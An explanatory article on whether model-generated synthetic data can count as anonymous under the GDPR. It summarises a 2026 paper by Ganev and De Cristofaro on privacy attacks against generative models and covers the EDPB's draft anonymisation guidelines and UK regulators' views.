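The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so vendors have a strong incentive to call synthetic data anonymous. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue in their 2026 paper that such claims must be based on the model, not on one dataset. Until about 2022, a vendor typically used a model to make one table and then discarded the model. Many products now let customers query the model, request particular kinds of record and generate as many tables as they like, so testing one table does not show whether the next is anonymous.

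European guidance traditionally names three risks, and the paper pairs each with an attack on the model. Singling out means isolating one person, which an attacker can test by querying the model with and without a target record. Linkability means connecting records to a person, which the paper approximates with membership inference. Inference means deducing an unknown detail, and in the matching attack, the attacker tries to guess it from known details. Reconstructing a whole record is relevant to all three risks. The paper concludes that synthetic data is not anonymous without further protection, that distance metrics do not make it anonymous, and that differential privacy can if developers apply it properly.

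Others are more optimistic. The paper quotes the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which argued that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible", and cites researchers who found the risks generally very low and the gain from differential privacy marginal. Ganev and De Cristofaro reply that those researchers measured distances between particular samples, which underestimates what a model leaks. Ganev works for SAS, which bought a synthetic data vendor that offers differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro's framework sets no level of attack success at which data stop being anonymous.

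The argument is strongest for models that customers can query. But it has some force even for a single table, because the table alone doesn't show whether a rare value would have appeared if the person who has it had been left out of the training data. Finding that out requires examining the training process.

Regulators are developing a compatible approach, though they start from the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July to update a 2014 opinion. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October. The draft sets three criteria, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data count as anonymous if they meet all three and need further analysis if they fail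 any.

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Ten recognizable patients among 10,000 rows would therefore bring the whole table under the GDPR unless the hospital handled those rows separately, even though the averages look perfect. The chance need not be zero, however, so a coincidental match is not automatically a breach.

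Whether the data are anonymous also depends on who holds them and what the holder could realistically do with them. The same table may be anonymous for a research institute that receives only the table, but not for a company that can also query the model that generated it. A contract that forbids the institute to identify patients supports the case for anonymity but cannot replace technical protection. Because attacks improve, the EDPB recommends reassessing the risk periodically.

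On the same day, the board adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which suggest that developers consider using synthetic data instead of personal data before they collect anything. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers. The Financial Conduct Authority has noted that distance-based metrics alone do not address every privacy concern.
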